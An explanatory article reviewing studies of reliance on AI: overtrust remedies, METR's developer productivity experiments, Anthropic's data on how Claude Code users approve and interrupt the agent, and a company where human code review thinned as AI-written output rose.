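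The researchers suggest that the effect could grow over time because people who are used to getting answers in seconds find working alone slower and harder than before, so they hand over more of the work. This is plausible, but the researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI and do not know how long the effect lasted.

Their results make it more believable that the chatbot in the news study had some immediate after-effect, but they do not explain the decline over four weeks. The week 0 score in that study also came from people who had just been using the chatbot, so an after-effect of constant size would have lowered the scores in all three sessions equally. To produce the decline, the after-effect would have had to get stronger with each session, which an experiment with a single session cannot show.

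### Confidence in one hard problem

People's confidence in their answers can also change while their accuracy stays the same. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, the survey in which people lost confidence in what they could do alone, also gave participants four maths problems in each of its three waves. The hardest was to maximise a profit under several constraints. Participants could use ChatGPT, and then said whether they thought the solution was correct.

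The share of people who thought their solution to this problem was correct rose from 63.6% in the first wave to 93.8% in the third, about six months later. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 10 of 20 to 11 of 23. (One summary table gives 13% for the third wave, which contradicts the paper's count.) Over the same period, the share of people who asked ChatGPT about the problem rose from 41% to 64%.

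The rise in confidence is based on very few people. The survey had 21 participants in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, and not everyone answered every question. The two percentages correspond to 7 out of 11 and 15 out of 16. If the two waves are treated as separate groups, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. Only 7 and then 14 people reported asking ChatGPT, so some of those who rated their solution had not used it.

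The participants were volunteers from one German campus, and they were not all the same people each time. Those who returned had seen the problem before, which could have made them more confident whether or not they used AI. There was no comparison group without AI. In the third wave, 15 people believed they had the right answer and only 11 participants in total had it, so at least four were confidently wrong. The survey cannot show that months of using AI caused their overconfidence.

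### Having the AI argue against itself

If people accept wrong answers because they trust an AI too much, the AI could give them reasons to doubt its advice. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right about 70% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

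The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore added a counter-explanation whenever a participant's trust was above 8. The AI still recommended its answer, but gave one or two reasons why that answer might be wrong, such as a symptom that fitted another illness better.

When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23%, depending on the task and the version of the AI, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8 to 20%. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance, comes from giving people reasons to believe the AI when their trust was low. The researchers also tested both remedies on science questions answered by a real language model, with 30 people in each group. When trust was high, people who saw counter-explanations switched to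 the AI's wrong answer 42.4% of the time, compared with 56.4% for those who didn't.

A simpler remedy was to make participants wait 10 seconds between seeing the AI's advice and making their final choice when their trust was above 8. This also reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy, but Srinivasan and Thomason tried it only on the science questions and show the effect in a chart without stating its size. Delaying the advice itself, with a message that the AI was thinking, did not help participants whose trust was low.

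Srinivasan and Thomason did not test either remedy over months. Each participant spent 15 to 20 minutes on the task, and each condition had only 20 or 30 people. Two parts of their method would also be hard to reproduce at work. Participants found out after every problem whether the AI had been right, whereas a developer who approves a coding agent's changes without checking them may not discover an error for weeks. Participants also reported their trust 30 times. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from behaviour instead, the best of their five methods correlated at only about 0.5 with participants' ratings, and none was good at identifying when trust was high.

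Long use could weaken the remedy. Counter-explanations helped less when participants saw them on every problem, and when the AI was also overconfident, highly trusting participants did worse than with no intervention. Someone who has worked with a fairly reliable AI for a year might rate their trust at 9 every day, so a system that responded to high trust would show them a counter-explanation on every problem.

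High trust can also be justified. If the chatbot in the news study had given people reasons to doubt its verdicts, it would often have steered them away from the right answer. Accuracy was much lower in the conversations about fakes where it did play devil's advocate, though there were only six of these.

Counter-explanations and pauses are meant to improve decisions while the AI is present, and Srinivasan and Thomason did not measure how people performed without it. To help people perform without the AI, Rani and colleagues favour a chatbot that asks questions instead of supplying answers. In their data, guiding questions correlated with better detection of fakes after the conversation (0.29). But they correlated more strongly (0.46) with how well people had done before the conversation, which the questions could not have influenced. The chatbot may have asked more of them when people were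 already doing well. A direct test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions, one that gives answers or no chatbot, and have them judge the same new items alone several weeks later.

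## Software developers who would not work without AI

Researchers who want to find out what AI adds to people's work, or how it has affected their skill, need participants who will do some of the work without it. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, recruited software developers willing to do this for an experiment in early 2025. When METR repeated the experiment later that year, more developers declined to take part, and many who joined withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without AI.

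### The first experiment

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source software developers for METR's first study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because every developer worked both ways, differences in ability between developers could not explain the result.

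The study ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running the Claude models of the time.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

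The developers reported their own times, but screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown. Becker and colleagues found several likely causes. The developers knew the code very well, the projects were large and full of unwritten conventions, and the AI was unreliable enough that developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools on large, familiar projects, and is now a historical result. In a May 2026 note on how to measure productivity, METR (2026) wrote that coding agents were completing some projects on their own that would take a person days or weeks. The developers' misjudgement remains more relevant, because people still decide when to use AI based on how much they think it helps.

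### Why the developers did not notice

The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, but they misjudged how much difference AI made to those times.

That difference is hard for developers to notice, because they do each task only once and never learn how long it would have taken the other way. Tasks also vary widely. Domenic Denicola, who took part in the study as maintainer of the jsdom project, expected one task with AI to take 30 minutes, and it took more than four hours. A bug fix without AI took six minutes instead of the expected 20.

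The study's confidence interval implies that, because of this variation, a developer who timed all of their own tasks (about 15 on average) and allowed for how hard each had looked beforehand would still have a margin of error of nearly a factor of two in either direction. They could not tell from personal experience whether AI was adding a fifth to the time their tasks took or cutting it by a fifth.

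Random variation explains why the developers did not learn from experience, but not why they tended to overestimate the AI. If it were the only problem, some would have overestimated the AI and others would have underestimated it by about as much.

One possible reason is that work with AI feels easier. The recordings show developers spending a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Denicola found repetitive jobs more engaging when he treated them as a game of getting the AI to do everything, though he didn't think they went faster. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that this was only because developers mistakenly believed it made them faster, and suggest that some may be trading speed for ease. But Nate Rush, who co-led the study, says in Davison's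 *Does AI really make coding faster?* that this ease does not fully explain the gap between perceived and actual speed.

Developers may also overestimate their progress if they judge it by how much code appears on the screen. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes research from MIT and the Wharton School on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for hosting code. Agents that work alongside the developer increased the number of lines written by 741%, but the number of software releases rose by only 20%.

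People also tend to judge AI by the tasks they do now, which differ from the ones they did before they had it. METR's note on measuring productivity gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but does not speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

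The speedup depends on which day's work one uses to measure it:

- The old day's work took 8 hours and would now take 6, a speedup of 8/6, or 1.33.
- The new day's work takes 8 hours and would once have taken 12, a speedup of 12/8, or 1.5.

The increase in value normally lies between the two speedups. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, a factor of 1.41. The gap between the speedups widens when AI makes one kind of work much faster. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the speedup is 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones, while value rises by a factor of 2.24. Engineers who estimate how long today's tasks would have taken by hand will therefore overstate what they have gained, even if they remember perfectly how long each task used to take.

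METR (2026) found the same pattern when it asked 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Knowing about the bias may have made them more accurate or too cautious.

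### The second experiment

METR started a new experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first study, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects. By then many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR cut the developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

METR (2026) published the results in February 2026, together with an explanation of why it did not trust them:

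| Experiment | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. METR was more concerned about the developers and tasks missing from the data. More developers than before said they did not want to do half their work without AI, and some stayed out of the study for that reason. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR does not know how many tasks they held back. One participant avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20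 hours without it.

This can hide a real speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves three hours out of 20, or 15%. If the developer submits only the seven, the experiment will measure no time saved.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup. That conclusion depends on developers knowing which of their tasks AI speeds up. The first experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, since its participants expected AI to save them time and it slowed them down. If the tasks developers held back were largely unrelated to how much AI would really have helped, METR would have lost data without much bias. But a developer who expects a task to take two hours with AI instead of 20 without it is probably right at least that AI would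 save time.

Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the harder ones, work without AI would look quicker than it was, which would again hide a speedup from AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Their estimates could be too high or too low, depending on whether they counted time spent on other work while an agent was running.

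The change between the two experiments is more striking than either of the later estimates. If the first result and the returning developers' result are independent, chance would produce a gap that wide only about one time in 40. Better AI is the obvious explanation, and METR thinks developers probably gain more from it than they did in early 2025.

Becker and colleagues had already raised another possibility, that developers who spend more and more time working with AI may get worse at working without it. The experiment compares time with AI to time without it, so the published estimates cannot distinguish slower unaided work from more helpful AI.

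### Two readings of the refusals

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, interprets the refusals as a sign that developers have become so dependent on AI that they won't work without it. Another possible explanation is that developers reasonably preferred a tool that now saves them time.

The refusals don't necessarily show dependence, even though dependence includes being unwilling, as well as unable, to work without AI. Developers who kept a task out of the experiment could still do it with AI the same afternoon, so they were choosing the method they expected to be quicker. Dependence would show if AI were unavailable and someone still didn't do work that mattered. The closest case in METR's data is the developer who finished none of the tasks without AI, but even that person may just have had better uses for their time than working for $50 an hour.

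The pay cut could have caused some refusals even if developers were as able to work without AI as before. Suppose a developer values their time at $100 an hour and is given the task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. At METR's new rate they lose $50 an hour, so doing the task by hand leaves them $900 worse off than doing it with AI. At the old rate they would have gained $50 an hour, so working by hand would have left them better off. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that rising expectations of AI mattered more than pay. But it cut the rate for everyone at once, so it can't measure how much each contributed.

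Some details fit the preference reading less well. After the first study, when METR was still paying $150 an hour, one participant said they would be unlikely to join again because they did not want to give up AI on half their work. At that time AI was slowing the group down on average. This developer may have been one of the few it helped, or may have wanted to keep a tool that only seemed to save time. Preferring AI because it saves time is reasonable to the extent that it does save time, and most of these developers had been wrong about their own speed.

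Habit may also play a part. A participant in the second study compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking Ubers. Such a person can still walk, but has less patience for it. The paper on the fractions experiments suggested that quick answers can have a similar effect. If so, people could become unwilling to work without AI long before they lose the ability, and could eventually lose it because they practise less.

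In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence. It used a language model to estimate the salaries, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. The answers also fit both readings, because people will pay a lot for something they can't do without and for something that makes them much faster.

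Most of the refusals that METR could observe seem better explained by preference than by an inability to work without AI. Developers held back particular tasks but agreed to do others by hand, which they could not have done if they had become unable to work alone. The developers who declined to take part at all may be different, but METR has no measurements of their work.

### Steady ratings, worse days

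Developers' own accounts over a longer period suggest that they prefer working with AI despite some drawbacks. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Of the 158 eligible engineers in the first round, 95 also completed the second. In each round, 84% of respondents said AI had improved their productivity, and 77% of those who answered twice gave the same rating both times.

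Over the same six months, the share of developers who said AI had worsened at least one of three aspects of their work rose from 14% to 27%, or from 13 to 25 of the 94 people with complete answers. The three aspects were how quickly they got useful feedback, how much mental effort they needed, and how well they could concentrate without interruption. In the second round, 19 of the 25 complained about concentration. One engineer reported spending less time "in the zone" and switching between tasks more often.

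Vella and Blincoe describe this as eroding experience, which is true of a growing minority but too strong for the group as a whole. The average ratings for mental effort and concentration fell by amounts that chance could explain, and both stayed on the positive side of neutral. The rating for feedback improved. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise in complaints. The statistical significance of that rise depends on how many people moved in the opposite direction, but even in the least favourable case, chance would produce a rise that large only about one time in 13.

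Productivity may have changed even though the engineers' ratings of it stayed steady. During those six months, 82% of the engineers changed which AI tools they used, and the average number of tools per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. It would be a coincidence if such different tools had helped them equally. The survey's second round also took place during METR's first experiment, in which developers believed AI was saving them time when it wasn't. The surveyed engineers worked on many kinds of software and may well have gained more than METR's developers, but their ratings can't show whether they did.

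Vella and Blincoe note that the survey also excluded anyone who had tried AI and given up, so the 84% describes only continuing users. Disillusioned engineers may also have been less inclined to fill in a second questionnaire.

In the second round, the people whose main concern about AI was becoming dependent on it reported the largest productivity gains. This makes sense, because people who gain the most from a tool have the most to lose if it disappears. They probably also use it the most, so they get less practice at their other skills.

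### What would tell dependence from preference

A useful experiment would randomly vary the pay offered for working without AI. If developers refuse at $50 an hour but agree at a rate that covers the extra time, they can do the work but want to be paid more for it. Refusal even at very high rates would suggest something closer to dependence, especially if developers also refused short tasks on which AI saves little time.

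Repeated tests of unassisted performance would show whether ability is changing. METR already has some relevant data, because the ten returning developers did tasks without AI in both experiments. If they took longer over comparable tasks in late 2025, that would be a sign of deskilling. But comparable tasks would be hard to find, because developers had become choosier about what they submitted. Their forecasts would not solve this, because a developer who has become slower may also forecast longer times. Researchers could avoid the problem by having the same developers repeat a fixed set of tasks without AI every few months, and by following a comparison group of developers who rarely use AI.

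Some researchers have tested coders without AI, but over much shorter periods. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) cites two such studies. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, people who used AI on unfamiliar coding tasks scored 17% lower on a later test of skill. In a study by Sankaranarayanan, 77% of people who had used AI without restrictions failed when they had to maintain their software without it, compared with 39% of those whose AI use had been more structured. These results are about failing to learn, whereas the developers in METR's second study already had a median of ten years' experience.

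The most direct test of whether developers depend on AI or merely prefer it would be to take it away for long enough to see the effects. METR has suggested a version of this for future surveys, in which respondents would name the payment they would want for losing AI for a month, and some of them would then lose it. Developers who merely prefer AI should be slower from the first day by roughly the time it used to save them, but still get the important work done. If they depend on it, some tasks should stall or go undone. If they depend on it because they are out of practice, their performance should also improve over the month as the skill comes back. For comparison, METR also suggests asking what payment people would want for giving up other productivity tools.

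METR has meanwhile tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants tried to make the same AI training program run faster, and METR randomly gave each of them either a newer or an older Claude model. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight. This design makes recruitment easier and shows how much the tools are improving, but it could not detect a decline in what developers can do on their own, because no participant works without AI.

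## How users of coding agents change their checking with experience

Developers who use a coding agent must decide how closely to watch it. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can switch on automatic approval, and Claude then works until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts it. In Anthropic's records of these choices, which cover far more people than METR could recruit, experienced users supervise the agent differently from new ones.

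### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and the median is about 45 seconds.

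The figures cover at most five months of anyone's use, because they include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, including weekends.

Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always approve automatically, while the other 80 never do. If 10 of the 20 and 15 of the 80 go on to complete 750 sessions, the rate of automatic approval rises from 20% among new users to 40% (10 of 25) among those who reach 750 sessions, although nobody has changed their habits. Comparing the same people at their 10th and 750th sessions would remove this problem.

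The default setting may also explain some of the rise. Everyone starts with manual approval, and Anthropic acknowledges that some users may simply have adjusted the product to suit their preferences as they got to know it.

### Complacency or a different way of supervising

Complacency could explain why experienced users approve more actions automatically. It explains less well why they also interrupt more often, because someone who has stopped watching has little reason to step in. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when something goes wrong. It also advises policymakers against requiring people to approve every action. Anthropic sells Claude Code and so benefits from this conclusion, but it also lists several weaknesses in the evidence.

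A user who approves every action by hand may still be careless, since someone who clicks "yes" forty times in an hour may read few of the requests. In an August 2026 post about automatic approval, Anthropic reported that human reviewers caught fewer dangerous requests as sessions grew longer. Some users who switched to automatic approval may therefore have given up little scrutiny.

Interruptions are also a rough measure of monitoring, because an impatient user can interrupt often without checking anything. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally.

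A user who approves actions by hand can stop a bad command by declining it, but once approval is automatic, the user has to interrupt the agent instead. Interruptions could therefore become more frequent even if users corrected the agent less often overall.

### How trust can feed on itself

Checking less can make an AI seem more reliable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI makes an error in 5% of its outputs, and a user catches 80% of the errors in the outputs they check. A user who checks every output finds errors in 4% of them (0.05 × 0.80).

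After some busy weeks, the user checks only a quarter of the outputs, chosen at random, and finds errors in 1% of all outputs (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.25). The AI's error rate hasn't changed, but the user now sees a quarter as many errors and concludes that the AI has improved, which seems to justify checking even less. If the user then checks only one output in 16, they find errors in 0.25% of all outputs and miss them in 4.75%.

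The user mistakenly counts errors per output produced instead of per output checked. A user who checks a quarter of 1,000 outputs finds 10 errors in 250 checks, which is still 4%, but dividing by all 1,000 outputs gives 1%. Missed errors can also correct this false impression if they surface later, for example when a program crashes, but the user's misplaced trust can keep growing until then.

Checking less isn't always a mistake, however. Another user may have learned where the AI tends to go wrong, so that the quarter they check contains 45 of the 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. This user still catches most of them:

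| What the user checks | Outputs checked | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 40 | 10 |
| A random quarter | 250 | 10 | 40 |
| The riskiest quarter | 250 | 36 | 14 |

The two users who check a quarter of the outputs would look the same in a record of how much they approved unseen. Telling them apart requires a count of the errors each missed, which Anthropic's figures on approvals and interruptions do not include. The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users still notice problems, because only about a third of interruptions clearly supply a correction or missing information. Neither figure measures how carefully anyone reviews the finished code, and in a company that review may be a colleague's job.

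The AI may also have improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent makes fewer errors, checking it less can be a sign of calibrated trust. But Claude judged whether those tasks had succeeded, and it may have overlooked errors that the user also missed.

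A better test would plant harmless mistakes in the agent's work and compare how many the same users miss in their first week and after six months. Giving everyone the same version of the agent both times would rule out changes in the agent as the cause of any difference.

### What expertise adds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how well the user seemed to understand the task in each session, based on how precise the instructions were, what the user asked it to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude or the other way round. Understanding the task is different from having experience with the agent. A programmer with 750 sessions may know nothing about the accounting rules that a Python script must follow, even though an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert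 on them.

On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice.

Experts' sessions also succeeded more often than novices'. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the record contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. These comparisons account for differences in the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

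People who understand the task can describe it precisely and notice when the agent makes a mistake, so they may need to approve fewer steps. Letting an agent do more between instructions therefore does not by itself indicate complacency. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving beyond the novice level, and experts did only slightly better than intermediate users.

The link between expertise and success may be partly circular, because Claude rated both from the same record. A person whose session went badly could look less expert. Some of the evidence of success also came from the user, as saved code or an explicit confirmation, so a session could be counted as a verified success even if the user had saved faulty code without reading it.

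The study also provides little evidence of how users change, because its sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. People would become better supervisors if months of use taught them more about their tasks, but they might approve more and notice less if they lost expertise because the agent did the work.

The rise in interruptions could also come from the longer runs in expert sessions. Suppose all users, whatever their experience, have a 1% chance of interrupting at each action. They would interrupt about 5% of turns with five actions and about 9% of turns with nine. If experienced users gave Claude more to do in each turn, the interruption rate per turn could nearly double without anyone watching more closely.

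### Careful with code, less careful with commands

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. If experienced users replace approval with monitoring, those who give agents more freedom should make up for it with other safeguards, but the survey showed no sign of this.

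The survey had separate questions about reviewing the code an agent writes and approving the actions it takes along the way. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, for example by deleting data or exposing a password. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and chance could easily explain the difference.

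Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed) were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands. But 70% of developers who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. Some developers may have discovered problems because they had approved actions carelessly.

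The answers give some support to both explanations of Anthropic's figures. 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but only 20% said they logged or audited its actions, so many would have no record to consult if they missed something. 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely mentally demanding.

Participants described their own habits at one point in time, so their answers cannot show that anyone became less careful. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. The sample may not resemble developers in general.

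Anthropic's data on software that other companies build with its models also show less human involvement in harder work. People were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude asks questions more often on complex tasks, which may partly make up for the reduced supervision, but it can only ask about problems it detects.

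### Repeated use does not always increase delegation

In some small studies, people delegated more to AI as they went on. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) studied 56 engineering students at a Milan university, who answered questions about seven short videos and inspected an AI's answers. After each video, the students said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it but verify the result, or delegate fully.

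The odds that the students would choose a higher level of delegation rose by a factor of 1.22 with each further task (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.45), or about 3.3 between the first task and the seventh. Their trust ratings did not rise correspondingly, so growing reliance is not necessarily evidence of growing trust. The students may have become tired or more used to the task. The whole study took about 15 minutes, and nobody actually handed over any work. Even when trust was high, students kept some control in 79% of cases.

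Long, Zhang and colleagues (*DoubleAgents*, 2026) observed 10 people over two days as they used an agent to organise a simulated series of talks. The participants became more comfortable handing over tasks and relied on the agent more. That may have been reasonable, because the agent turned their corrections into rules and email templates for later use. They still wanted control over unusual cases and actions that depended on context.

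A much longer study of the general public found the opposite trend. It covered more than 1,000 people in the United States in six waves over ten months, according to WRKdefined's podcast summary, *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*. Participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI, especially for personal matters, though their willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. They also became less willing to disclose information to AI. The summary does not give the size of these changes.

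The design matches a panel in the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, so this is very probably the same study. The German institute surveyed people every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* reports that 1,007 people took part in the first wave and 434 in the last. This 57% drop-out could have distorted the trend in either direction. Average willingness could fall without anyone changing their mind if AI enthusiasts were more likely to drop out, while the real fall could be larger than the reported one if disappointed users were more likely to leave.

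WRKdefined interprets the decline as calibration, meaning that people learned where AI was useful. That is possible, but becoming less willing to delegate is better calibration only if people had previously expected too much. Showing this would require comparing the tasks people were willing to delegate with how well the AI did them. If the AI improved over the ten months while people became more reluctant to use it, some of them may have begun to trust it too little.

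*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which compares surveys from before and after the boom, also found growing reluctance to let AI make decisions about matters such as medical diagnosis or releasing prisoners while humans intervene only when needed. Hiring was an exception, with support rising slightly from 17.7% to 20.1%. These decisions seriously affect other people's lives, so the answers may be a poor guide to how someone supervises a coding agent.

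The decline in the American panel and the rise in automatic approval could both be real. People who give up on Claude Code drop out of Anthropic's data, while panel members who lose interest in AI can keep answering the survey and lower the average. The kind of work also matters, because a developer can often test whether a program runs, but it is harder to test whether an AI has written the right letter to a friend.

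## A company that doubled its code output and thinned its human review

When a developer at a company supervises a coding agent, a colleague usually also reads the new code before it goes into the product. One software company gave up part of this second review as its developers produced more code with AI.

### How a team reviews code

A developer submits work as a pull request. In code review, colleagues read the changes, comment on particular lines, ask for corrections and approve the result. The developer then merges it into the team's shared code. If the change causes trouble later, someone can revert (undo) it with another pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists catching bugs early and keeping a record of what changed and why among the reasons to work this way.

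Developers also learn about their own system by reviewing each other's code. Suppose a developer at an online shop changes how the checkout calculates delivery charges. The colleague who reviews the change asks why it leaves out islands, and learns that a different courier serves them. If island customers complain about a wrong charge six months later, both developers will know where to look.

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but reviews dealt with defects less than people expected and also spread knowledge of the code through the team. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) adds shared ownership of the code to the known benefits. Even if an automated reviewer found every bug, the colleague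 at the online shop would still know nothing about island deliveries.

### An order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools, mainly Cursor and later Claude Code, and set no limit on their use.

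The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, so they could follow people from before most of them used AI until ten months after the order. The early users had already been far more productive than non-users before they started using AI, so the researchers couldn't simply compare the two groups.

Instead, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%, the estimated effect of AI is an 18% increase (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18). Economists call this difference-in-differences. Developers started in different months (a staggered design), which helps separate the effect of AI use from events that affected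 everyone at once, such as the order itself.

The method assumes that, without AI, a developer's output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues' output. Developers' output was flat in the months before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. The assumption would still fail if people tended to start using AI in the same month they decided to work harder.

### Twelve per cent more at first

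Output barely changed when the order went out. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and grew as they used it more. In April 2026, the tenth month after the order, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

He and colleagues attribute only part of the doubling to AI. Their preferred model, which allows for everything that affected the whole company in a given month, can be written as

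ln(output ÷ output before AI) = 0.11 + 0.025 × ln(1 + lines of AI-written code so far).

In the first month the developer has no earlier AI-written code, so output rises by a factor of e^0.11, or about 12%. After 1,000 lines of AI-written code the predicted gain is 33%, and at the levels of use that developers had reached by April 2026 it is 46%. Most of the growth therefore comes early, though this is partly a result of the researchers' choice to use a logarithm.

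A month-by-month analysis gives larger gains of 51% after three months of use, 55% after six and 99% after nine. But it adjusts only for the date of the order, not for each calendar month. Developers who started soon after the order reached their ninth month in spring 2026, when output was rising across the company and better models had arrived. The researchers could not measure the effect of new models separately, because a made-up release date in a month without a launch appeared to have as large an effect as the real dates.

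Two other statistical methods, which never use people who already had AI as the comparison group, estimate average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. We can be fairly confident that AI raised output at this company, but not that it doubled output. In repositories (collections of code) created before 2022, the gain was small and could have been due to chance. Similarly, METR found no speedup on mature projects in early 2025.

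The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers probably didn't meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. They also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that people merely gamed the measure, but they don't show how much the extra code was worth to customers.

### Who still read the code

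Reviewers could not keep up with this growth. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

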